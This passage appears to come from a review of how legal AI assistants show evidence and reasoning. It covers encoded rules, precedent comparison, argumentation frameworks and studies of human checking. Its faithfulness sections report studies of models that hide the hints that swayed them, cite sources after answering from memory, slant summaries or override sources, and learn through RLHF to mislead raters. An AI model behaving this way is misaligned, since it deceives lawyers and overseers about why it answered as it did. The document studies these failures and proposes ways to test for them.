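An error rate counts minor and serious errors equally. In the Stanford study, naming the wrong judge as the author of an opinion counted as much as stating the opposite of its holding, although only the second is likely to lose a case. Vals AI used a three-point scale that separates minor errors from serious ones, but the average score doesn't show how many there were of each.

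Missed authorities are harder to score. The Stanford graders counted a partial answer as correct if it contained no errors, so an answer to the lease question that never mentioned *Marsh v. Reed* could have passed as accurate. Vals AI's graders did take off points when a response lacked the sources in the model answer, but they combined this with other faults in one score, which doesn't show how often a product missed a controlling decision. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine omitted authority as well as cited authority, and should ask whether each source has force in the right court on the right date. To check for omissions, experts could list the authorities an answer needs. For the lease question, these are section 12 and three decisions. The assistant in the opening example missed only *Marsh v. Reed*,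 so it found three of the four, or 75%. Experts will not always agree on the list, and for some questions the possible sources are almost endless.

The tests also don't measure the chance that a lawyer catches an error (d in the checking model), which can matter more than the error rate. Suppose one assistant makes an error in 17% of its answers, usually by inventing a case, and lawyers catch 90% of these errors. Another makes an error in 10% of its answers, usually by misstating a real holding, and lawyers catch 30% of them. Lawyers would miss errors in 1.7% of the first assistant's answers and 7% of the second's, so the second would mislead them about four times as often despite its better test score.

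## How can a system show the steps from evidence to conclusion?

An assistant that quoted section 12 and all three lease decisions correctly would still have to show how they lead to its conclusion. The four main methods are to encode the law as rules, compare the dispute with past cases, calculate which arguments survive the objections to them, or have a language model write out the reasoning in prose. The word "frequently" is a problem for all four, in different ways.

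### Encoding the law as rules

A rule-based system stores legal conditions so that software can test them one at a time. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues translated the rules by hand for their system, which checks whether police agencies may share personal data. One of their examples is Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers sensitive data such as a person's health, religion or ethnic origin. An agency may process such data only if the processing is strictly necessary and the agency safeguards the person's rights. At least one of three other conditions must also hold: the law authorises the processing, the processing protects someone's vital interests, or the person has made the data public.

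The researchers turned this article into four rules:

- An applicability rule tests whether the article concerns the situation at all, which it does whenever the data are sensitive.
- A compliance rule tests the conditions above and gives permission if the situation meets them.
- A default rule, which the article implies but does not state, prohibits the processing of sensitive data.
- An exception rule cancels the prohibition when the compliance rule gives permission.

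If the rules yield a decision, the system returns it with the provisions behind it. Otherwise, it works out what is missing. For each applicable rule, it builds a decision tree with one condition at each branching point. If the law requires two conditions together, a "yes" to the first leads to the second and a "no" ends the search. If either condition is enough, a "no" to the first leads to the second.

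The simplest search follows each tree to its first failure and ranks the rule it got furthest through as the closest to being met. This can waste time, because an officer who supplies one missing fact may learn only on the next run that the system needs another. The ranking can also mislead, since a rule that fails one early condition ranks below one that fails its last three. The improved version records the failed condition, deletes it from the rule along with any conditions that depend on it, and tests what remains. It repeats this until the shortened rule passes, and can then ask the officer for all the missing facts at once.

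A version for leases would have a default rule that the lease continues, with an exception if the tenant frequently pays late and the landlord suffers serious harm. A lawyer who entered only the payment dates should see that the landlord has not yet shown serious harm, and get a question about that harm. Each step is easy to follow, and the conditions on the screen are the ones the program tested, as with MYCIN.

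However, the default rule seems to prevent the system from asking some of these questions. In the published algorithm, the system requests more information only when the situation triggers neither a permission nor a prohibition, but sensitive data always trigger the default prohibition. An officer who forgot to say that the processing was necessary would apparently get a refusal instead of a question. In the lease example, if the user said nothing about harm, the system would conclude, "The landlord may not end the lease." Checking for missing facts before applying any default would be safer. The researchers have tested only proofs of concept so far, so there is no evidence of how often the default would block a needed question in practice.

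The word "frequently" is harder to encode because software cannot test the condition until someone decides what the word means, and the three lease decisions give only examples. Someone encoding section 12 could set the threshold at four a year, but every answer would look exact even though no court has adopted that number.

### Comparing the dispute with past cases

Lawyers don't need a definition of "frequently" because they can argue from examples. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes how HYPO, the trade secret program, used past cases to justify arguments in fields that lack a strong general theory. HYPO described cases by dimensions, which are features that can favour one side more or less strongly. In a lease dispute, the number of late payments would be a dimension. CATO used simpler factors, which are either present or absent. Ignoring a written warning would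 be a factor in the landlord's favour.

| Case | Late payments | Period | Tenant ignored a written warning | Frequently late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alder v. Finch* | 7 | 12 months | Not stated | Yes |
| *Birch v. Lowe* | 2 | 3 months | No | No |
| *Marsh v. Reed* | 2 | 5 months | Yes | Yes |
| This tenant | 2 | 5 months | Unknown | Undecided |

The landlord's best analogy is *Marsh v. Reed*, which matches this case in both the number of payments and the period. The tenant would try to distinguish it. Ashley, in *Distinguishing*, treats a distinction as a factual difference tied to a reason for deciding the cases differently, so the larger flat in *Marsh* would not help her. It would help to show that she, unlike the tenant in *Marsh*, never received a warning, because a tenant who ignores a warning knows that the landlord objects. She could then cite *Birch v. Lowe*, and the landlord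 could reply that the lateness there lasted three months rather than five. A lawyer who read this exchange would know to ask about the warning first.

CATO also arranged factors in a hierarchy that linked them to legal issues, so that students could practise emphasising or downplaying a distinction. Suppose this tenant received no written warning but twice promised to pay on time. The landlord could downplay this distinction by arguing that a broken promise, like an ignored warning, shows that the tenant knew she was in the wrong and carried on.

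Later researchers asked when a precedent constrains a court, a question Bench-Capon introduces in *HYPO'S Legacy*. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* describes one approach, which is to write each precedent as two rules, one for each side, and a priority between them. *Marsh v. Reed*, for example, might give a rule that two late payments favour the tenant, a rule that an ignored written warning favours the landlord, and a priority for the second rule over the first. If the landlord had only complained by telephone, no priority would apply, and the system could not determine who wins because the law does not settle that case either.

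JusticeBot, the Quebec housing tool, combines rules with cases. Its flowchart follows the conditions judges apply. For a vague condition, it shows up to five summaries of decisions in which the judge found the condition met and up to five in which the judge found it not met. The user then guesses how a judge would see the new situation, and the tool retrieves the outcomes of cases in which judges made the same findings. Westermann and Benyekhlef left the guess to the user because earlier research had shown that the outcome of a new case is hard to predict. They concede that a user who guesses wrong may get the wrong information.

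The method depends heavily on its summaries. In an invented sample from their paper, a judge finds that a tenant was not frequently late because she had been late only twice in the past five months. The numbers match those in the lease example, but the sample does not mention warnings. An equally brief summary of *Marsh v. Reed* would lead landlords to believe that two late payments in five months are enough. The method also favors commonplace decisions over landmark ones, since they show what judges typically do. That suits a tenant deciding whether to settle, but a lawyer arguing before a court that must follow *Marsh v. Reed* needs to see that decision first.

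Building such a tool takes a lot of reading. Legal experts wrote 127 criteria and 146 conclusions for landlord and tenant disputes in one province. Their reading turned up steps that are missing from the legislation. In bedbug cases, for example, judges also ask whether the landlord responded quickly and whether the tenant cooperated. Even so, in a 60-day period in spring 2023, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords chose "Other" when asked about their problem. Either the tool did not cover the problem or they could not find the right option.

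### Calculating which arguments survive

*Marsh v. Reed* creates an exception for tenants who ignore warnings, and a further fact could defeat the exception. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, worked out how to calculate the result of such an exchange. He wanted a scientific account of the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". His theory needs only a few definitions:

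- An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a list of which arguments attack which. What the arguments contain plays no part in the calculation.
- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- A set S defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of S attacks the attacker. Dung calls such an argument acceptable with respect to S.
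- F(S) is the set of all the arguments that S defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. It contains the arguments that a cautious reasoner should accept.

If the number of arguments is finite, there is a simple way to find the grounded extension, which Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, set out. Start with the empty set, ∅, and apply F repeatedly until nothing changes. Suppose the lawyers in the lease dispute have made three arguments:

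- A: The tenant is not frequently late, because two late payments were not enough in *Birch v. Lowe*.
- B: She is frequently late, because she ignored a written warning, and two late payments after a warning were enough in *Marsh v. Reed*.
- C: She did not ignore a warning, because the landlord sent it to the wrong address.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The calculation takes three steps:

1. F(∅) = {C}. Nothing attacks C, so it needs no defence. A and B both have attackers, and the empty set cannot attack anything.
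2. F({C}) = {A, C}. The only attacker of A is B, and C attacks B.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing has changed, so this is the grounded extension.

The tenant is therefore not frequently late. If nobody had raised C, the grounded extension would have been {B}, and the landlord would have had to prove only serious harm.

Now suppose the landlord produces a delivery receipt showing that the warning reached the tenant. Call this argument D. It contradicts C, so C and D attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty, and so is the grounded extension. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are conflict-free sets that defend all their members and cannot be enlarged without losing one of those properties. There are two here, {A, C} for the tenant and {B, D} for the landlord. From these, a judge can see that the question of frequent lateness depends on whether the letter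 arrived.

It is easy to make mistakes when applying Dung's definitions by hand. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* works through a dispute between a driver and a pedestrian who crossed on a red light. It concludes that the pedestrian wins under preferred semantics because the pedestrian's five arguments form the largest set. But Dung's definition does not compare the sizes of separate sets. A set of four arguments also qualifies, and it includes the argument that the pedestrian ran out unpredictably, which defeats the pedestrian's claim. The grounded extension contains only two arguments, that the pedestrian was a child and that the driver was speeding. On this graph, they do not settle who was at fault without knowing whether the driver was distracted. Software that applied the definitions would have found both the five-argument set and the four-argument set.

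But software cannot tell whether the list of attacks is right. Someone has to write the arguments and decide which ones conflict. Language models can now do this, but Han and colleagues found that adding a formal calculation does not reliably improve the answers. They tested an existing method, ArgLLM, in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and a formula combines their estimated strengths. ArgLLM was right about 65% of the time on six sets of debates and discussions, compared with 74% for a language model that answered directly. Their own method, which builds the arguments around what each speaker actually said, reached 78%. A decision model, which gives probabilities instead of text, got 77% without using any arguments.

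Formal argumentation lets a reader point to a particular attack and dispute it. For a lawyer, that is a better reason to use it than an accuracy gain of only one percentage point. These accuracy scores do not measure whether readers dispute attacks successfully.

### Writing the reasoning in prose

A language model can write a reasoned answer to almost any legal question without anyone encoding anything beforehand. The reasoned lease answer at the start is an example. To keep the model on topic, designers can first extract the relevant facts and provisions, then instruct it to reason only from those.

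*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that showed these steps when taking the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The system extracted facts such as filing dates and fees. Ordinary software then calculated the deadline for the appeal and wrote the procedural findings from fixed sentences. For the substance of the dispute, the system listed each allegation with its facts and the provisions the appellant cited. It marked an allegation as undecidable if important facts were missing. For each remaining allegation, a language model had to justify its decision by linking the listed facts to the listed provisions.

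GPT-4.1 extracted the procedural facts from 101 real cases with an average accuracy of about 98%. But the written judgments all fell short of the pass mark of 50 out of 100. The official examiners gave 37 points to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet and 8 to Bielik, a small Polish model, and all three scored zero for their use of legal provisions. GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that the case did not contain, and Claude 4 Sonnet cited provisions that do not exist. Evidently, telling a model which provisions to use is not enough, and a program has to enforce the list.

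The restriction may also have done some harm. The examiners criticised GPT-4.1 for relying on the provisions that the exam scenario had already cited. A system that uses only the law cited in the appellant's allegations cannot apply a provision that the appellant overlooked. In the lease dispute, a model confined to the landlord's letter might find only *Alder v. Finch* and write a coherent argument that omits *Birch v. Lowe*. The list of permitted sources should therefore come from an independent search.

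Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the same judgments. It gave them 88, 90 and 85 points, including 28 out of 30 for legal provisions each time. The human examiners admitted that the judgments had looked correct to them too at first glance. The tested models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the gap between 8 points and 85 for the same text is a good reason not to accept reasoning just because another model gave it a high score.

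*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) reports a more favourable result from India. Its system breaks an appeal into decision points, each recording an issue, who decided it, the outcome and, where available, the reasons and the date. The system then writes an explanation in five parts: the facts, the legal issues, the applicable law, the reasoning and the predicted conclusion. Using GPT-4o mini, it correctly classified 82% of 3,044 appeals as granted or dismissed. Three practising advocates rated 25 of its explanations, giving them an average of 4.96 out of 5 for connecting the facts to the predicted outcome.

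The system reads the deciding court's own findings, including the last sentence it identifies as that court's ruling. Nair and Anish call this prediction, but it is closer to reading a decision and reporting who won, and 82% is not impressive for that task. The advocates rated how well an explanation supports the predicted outcome, even if the prediction is wrong.

The decision points themselves look more useful. When the researchers left them out, accuracy on a smaller set of 56 appeals fell from 80% to 72%. A decision point for *Birch v. Lowe* would record that the appeal court, not the landlord's lawyer, decided whether two late payments in three months were frequent, and that it decided they were not. If an assistant extracted that record correctly, it would be less likely to mistake a rejected argument for a holding.

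### Which method suits which step

None of these studies compares all four methods on the same legal questions, so the following ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

| Method | Coverage | Cost of building | Ease of checking each step | Handling of "frequently" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded rules | Only the provisions that experts have encoded | High, and experts must update the rules when the law changes | Easy, if the reader can compare each rule with the statute | Needs a definition, or an answer from the user |
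| Past cases | Only topics with annotated decisions | High, because experts must read and annotate the decisions | Moderate, since the reader has to compare facts and may need to open the decisions | Shows examples on both sides |
| Formal argumentation | Any dispute for which someone has listed the arguments | Low for the calculation, higher for the arguments and attacks | Easy for the calculation, harder for each attack | Sets out rival readings but cannot choose without a reason to prefer one |
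| Prose from a language model | Almost any question | Low | Hard, because prose can skip a step or blur it | Can discuss the cases, but may present a guess as settled law |

Combining these methods seems better than using any one alone. A rule can ensure that an answer addresses both conditions of section 12. Past decisions are the best guide to what "frequently" means. An argument graph is worth the effort when exceptions accumulate, as they did with the warning letter. A language model can find the facts, draft the arguments and put the result into readable prose, if a lawyer can inspect what it passed to the other parts of the system.

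### Valid steps from false premises

A derivation is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Software can guarantee validity for rules and argument graphs, but it can't guarantee that the premises are true. Suppose the person encoding section 12 wrote "or" where the Act has "and", so that either frequent lateness or serious harm is enough. A landlord who proved serious harm after a single late payment would get permission to end the lease. The system would cite the right section and apply the encoded rule correctly. In Toulmin's terms, the error would be in the warrant rather than the data.

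Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most contradictions between rules to come from wrongly encoded rules or missing exceptions, and their system refers such conflicts to an expert. That catches some mistakes, but the wrong "or" might never contradict another rule. Displaying the statute beside the encoded version would help more, because any lawyer could spot the difference. Designers can also run the rules on decided cases. Westermann and Benyekhlef describe a similar check, in which each decision that follows the same path as the flowchart adds evidence that the flowchart is right. Testing the faulty version of section 12 on *Birch v. Lowe* would expose the mistake only if the landlord in that case had suffered serious harm, because otherwise the faulty rule would give the right result.

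Precedent does not protect against a misread fact in a new case. Suppose the landlord's ledger records when a bookkeeper entered each payment, not when it arrived. An assistant that took these for payment dates might count seven late payments in twelve months when the tenant was late only twice. It would then apply *Alder v. Finch* correctly but still reach the wrong conclusion. A lawyer could reread the legal argument without noticing the error. To find it, she would have to compare the ledger with the tenant's bank statements.

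## Is the reasoning shown the reasoning that produced the answer?

A lawyer can establish that an argument is sound by checking its premises and steps, but this doesn't show that the assistant used that argument to reach its conclusion. If she began her question with "My client is sure he can end this lease," the assistant might side with the landlord because of that remark, then build an argument from *Alder v. Finch* without mentioning the remark. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning matches what produced the output.

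### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the reasoning would include the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their hints included attributing an answer to an authority and arranging the example questions so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that the hints systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the hints in their explanations.

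Newer "reasoning models" learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer, but that chain can leave out information that affected the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more complete.

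Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The rates at which the models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending more on the model's family and training than on its size. The models mentioned hints that the user favoured an answer, like the remark about the landlord, 53.9% of the time. A keyword count found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that most lawyers read. These figures are rough because three ways of grading the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

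A legal assistant may also pick up a preference from material it retrieves, such as a client's emails. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) put identical text about a user's preferences either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They checked whether the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this was less common when the preference came through the tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

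Some answers counted as unmentioned influence in this experiment may have matched the planted preference by chance, since each question had two sides and answers matched 43–58% of the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue. The comparison between the two channels is more convincing than the absolute rates because the wording was the same in both.

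### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Reasoning can also be unfaithful without any hint, if the model's answer is fixed before it writes the steps. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They compared the probe with a second language model that could read only the text written so far.

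On questions that mostly required recall, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and its text moved towards the answer together, which suggests the model needed the written steps. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, the other large model.

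The lease question contains both kinds of task. Stating the two conditions of a well-known statute is recall, while reconciling three decisions is closer to the science questions. This study didn't test whether the pattern carries over to law. If it does, the displayed reasoning would be more genuine for reconciling the decisions, where a lawyer most needs it.

A hint can disconnect much of a model's written reasoning from its answer, even when the hint doesn't change the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) looked at which steps in a chain of thought affected the final answer. Adding a hint sharply reduced the number of such steps, even in the 37 of 100 examples where the model gave the same answer without the hint.

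### Citations added after the fact

A citation may not show where a statement came from, because a model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as correct if the passage supports the statement, and as faithful only if the passage also helped produce it. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

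*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a test that plants a few words from a model's answer in another passage and checks whether the citation moves there. In one example, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

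Khan and Bhuyan also compared the results with what happened when they planted nothing. In one version of the test, the models cited 79–90% of the doctored passages, but they had cited all of those passages before the planting too. In the main version, which used only passages the answer had not cited, 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of citations moved on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% moved on a set based on web pages. Three models that had received further training with rewards for correct answers did no better.

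A moved citation shows that the model was matching words, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this by changing a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, and asking the question again. Applied to *Alder v. Finch*, the test would change "seven late payments" to "nine" throughout the retrieved text. The assistant used the text if it now answers "nine", and its memory if it still answers "seven".

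Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of these claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. Stranger edits led to more claims from memory. For one mid-sized model, the share was 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model might use an ordinary passage but reject an absurd one, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to normal use. All six models are small by current standards. The share of claims from memory rose with size in the one model family tested at several sizes, but nobody knows whether it keeps rising in the much larger models used in commercial products.

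Abbas and colleagues also found that software for judging whether a passage supports a claim could not identify which claims a model had made from memory. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. This accounts well for ordinary use, where there is no mismatch for the software to detect. But in the experiment, the edited passages contradicted the remembered facts. A competent checker should have detected the conflict, so the result also reflects the software's weakness.

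If a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees, a lawyer who reads the passage loses nothing. The danger is greatest when the law is well known and has recently changed. When the mid-sized model could produce a fact without any passages, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. An assistant might retrieve the amended text of a well-known statute, state the old rule and cite the new text. A lawyer who opened the citation would see the mistake.

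### Accurate sentences, misleading selection

Suppose the record of the lease dispute contains four facts. The tenant paid late twice in five months, and the landlord had to borrow money to cover his mortgage. One of the late payments arrived a single day late because of a bank holiday, and the landlord had accepted late rent for years without complaint. Two assistants could summarise this record as follows:

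> The tenant paid late twice in five months. The landlord had to borrow money to cover his mortgage.

> One of the tenant's payments arrived a day late because of a bank holiday. The landlord had accepted late rent for years without complaint.

Every sentence is true, and a citation to the record would support each one. But a judge who read only the first summary would probably think worse of the tenant than one who read only the second. Both summaries would get full marks on a test that grades each sentence separately.

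Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, measured selection directly. They took 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law, and had two language models summarise each one for different roles. In criminal cases the roles were judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer and no role at all. Other models listed the facts and legal reasons in each decision, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to one side, and checked which ones appeared in each summary. The favourability score is

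share of favourable items included − share of unfavourable items included.

From the landlord's point of view, the first lease summary scores 2/2 − 0/2 = 1 and the second scores −1.

The real scores were much closer to zero. By one grader's count, summaries for defence lawyers scored 0.012 on facts and those for prosecutors 0.001, both favouring the defence. Summaries written for no particular role scored 0.047, so on this measure they leaned further towards the defence than those written for defence lawyers. The difference between roles was clearer in the legal reasons. Summaries for every role included a smaller share of the reasons that helped the defence than of those that hurt it, but the gap was 2.5 percentage points for defence lawyers and 9.3 for prosecutors. Defence summaries also left out more of the facts than neutral ones, although those from OpenAI's o1 model were about twice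 as long.

Three annotators with Swiss legal training, who rated the summaries of ten cases, saw a much larger effect. In the criminal cases, they judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. Order and emphasis may explain why the annotators saw a larger effect than the counts showed, since the model was instructed to start with arguments supporting the client. The results are also less surprising because the model was asked to help one side. Cho and colleagues worry more about assistants that infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant their summaries without being asked, but they did not test this.

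A model can also change a summary because it rejects the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models report sources faithfully. On one group of sources, 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning traces contained a justification for overriding the source, usually that it was misinformation. By contrast, 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's traces were faithful to the task. A lawyer who asks for a summary of the other side's expert report needs the summary to include the report's errors, because she has to rebut them. The model's reasoning would show the override, but she would miss it if she read only the summary.

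### Training that rewards persuasion

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters can't tell a good argument from a merely convincing one, this training may reward the second.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and people with access to the story had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

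A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found serious flaws in the training. The software cut the stories so short that in about 87% of examples the model could not have worked out the answer. The program that scored the model's arguments was not given the story. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign of misleading behaviour disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges.

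Given the critique, the original study is poor evidence about well-run training. But a lawyer who clicks "thumbs up" on an answer without opening the cases is also scoring it without seeing the source. A company that trains a legal assistant on such ratings would repeat the flaw the critics found. The critics accept that training on users' feedback has led real products to mislead people.

The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also support the general concern. They tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Specialised training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

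The choice of reward can also help the reader. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write hints that help people tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. People who saw no hints were right 50.2% of the time. Training the model on which hints people preferred barely helped, while rewarding it when people decided correctly raised their accuracy to 63.8%. The second method requires a known right answer for each training example, so it would be hard to apply to the word "frequently" in section 12, but a company could use it for questions such as whether a court has overruled a decision.

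### Does it matter what caused the answer?

Some people hold that a sound argument is enough, whatever produced the conclusion. An appeal court reviewing a judgment asks whether the written reasons support the result, regardless of whether the trial judge decided before finding *Birch v. Lowe*. Górski's case for justification over causal explanation rests on the same idea. On this view, an argument invented after the fact is as good as any other if someone can check it.

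Others reply that checking has limits. Wallat and colleagues give legal research as an example of a field where documents are so complex that readers may struggle to confirm an answer from its citations alone. They argue that trust there also requires knowing whether the system used the documents it cites. The comparison with judges also leaves out the safeguards around them. A judge who owns shares in the landlord's company must step aside, even if her reasons would have been good. She also hears from both parties, so the tenant's lawyer can point out a decision she has overlooked, whereas an assistant that works for one lawyer has no opponent to point out what it left out.

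Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose that methods of legal interpretation, such as reasoning from past cases, should guide how AI systems make decisions. Such methods don't restrain a system's decisions if it picks a conclusion first and adds precedents later, because they then affect only its written explanation.

The argument alone is enough when the question is narrow, the reader can check every step, and someone else has looked for contrary material. Suppose both lawyers have researched the lease and given the judge all three decisions. If an assistant then argues that *Birch v. Lowe* applies because the tenant never received a warning, the judge can accept or reject the argument on its merits, whether or not an email swayed the assistant.

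Hidden causes matter when the reader relies on the assistant's selection. A legal aid office might use an assistant to summarise 1,000 tenants' files and turn away those who seem to have no defence. If landlords' letters in the files lead the assistant to leave out a good defence in 5% of cases, the office could wrongly turn away 50 tenants. Staff who checked the citations would find nothing wrong if each summary cited its file accurately.

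They also matter to anyone deciding whether to buy a system or let it work with less supervision. An assistant that follows its user's wishes could tell a landlord's lawyer that two late payments are enough and a tenant's lawyer that they are not. The law is open enough to support a respectable argument for each answer, so only someone who saw both would realise that the facts had made no difference.

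Asking the assistant what influenced its answer is unreliable because stated reasoning so often omits a hint. Users can run a version of the researchers' test themselves. A lawyer could ask the lease question once for the landlord, once for the tenant and once without naming a client, then compare the conclusions and the authorities cited. Cho and colleagues suggest that software could display what each version left out. If *Birch v. Lowe* appears only in the tenant's version, the lawyer knows that the answers are slanted and that she needs to read that case. But the comparison reveals only the influences she thinks to vary, and if the search never found *Marsh v. Reed*, all three versions will omit it.

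## Do people catch more errors when they see evidence and reasoning?

Evidence and reasoning protect a lawyer only if she notices when the answer they support is wrong. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, tested which kinds of support help people notice errors. They showed 162 members of the American public AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers contained plausible mistakes that the researchers had asked the model to make. For example, one article reported that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The false answer instead gave a 35% rise in breeding success.

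Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. A third could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs that BM25, the word-matching formula, ranked highest for that answer, and the rest saw an explanation written by a language model.

| Support | Mean time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) | Correct answers rejected (calculated) |
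|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The times cover correct judgments only. The last two columns are calculations from the reported averages. Let r be the share of wrong answers that people rejected, and h the share of correct answers that they accepted. Since 70% of the answers were correct and 30% were wrong,

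accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3r

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − r)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.6r − 0.3, so

r = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 40%. The results are approximate because the 30% was an average. But Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on the wrong answers alone, and the explanation group did significantly worse than each of the others.

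### Why the fastest check was the worst

Most of this difference does not show up in overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly among the three groups. Out of 100 answers, people with explanations accepted about 18 wrong ones and rejected one correct one, for a total of about 19 mistakes. People with passages accepted about 6 wrong ones and rejected 11 correct ones, for a total of about 17. Accepting a wrong answer is worse for a lawyer, who may face sanctions if she files a bad citation but loses only a few minutes if she rechecks a good one.

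The checking model, in which a check is worthwhile when q × d × L > c, can express this in dollars. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs $100 and the reader's time costs $300 an hour. With q at 0.3, reading the explanation costs $2.12 and prevents an expected loss of about $12, while reading the passages costs $2.75 and prevents about $24. Choosing the explanation therefore saves 63 cents of reading time but adds about $12 in expected losses. False alarms reduce the passages' advantage only slightly. If rechecking each correct answer that was rejected cost $10, the passages would cost about $1 more per answer than the explanation.

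Participants gave no sign of knowing that they had missed anything. Their average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. People who saw explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the full article, but they trusted the AI that produced the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who saw the full article and 4.3 for those who saw the passages).

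The experiment's instructions probably made the explanations more harmful. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations, which may account for some of the 40% of errors that people caught. So participants thought they were reading a review when they were mostly reading a case for the answer. An AI that had been asked to check the answers might have helped them more. Still, an assistant that explains its own answer is also making a case for it, and a busy lawyer could easily mistake that explanation for a review.

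The type of answer mattered too. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as where a study took place, from those that combined several points, such as the main finding or a list of threats. For simple answers, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For combined answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Most legal answers combine several points. Three paragraphs could confirm the number of late payments in *Birch v. Lowe*, but might leave out the remark about written warnings.

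The participants were lay readers paid $12 an hour to check science journalism, and they had no stake in the result. Each person had only one form of support. Those given passages or explanations could not open the article, but a lawyer can usually open the source. No group saw the answers alone, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better or worse than no explanation.

### Earlier experiments with explanations

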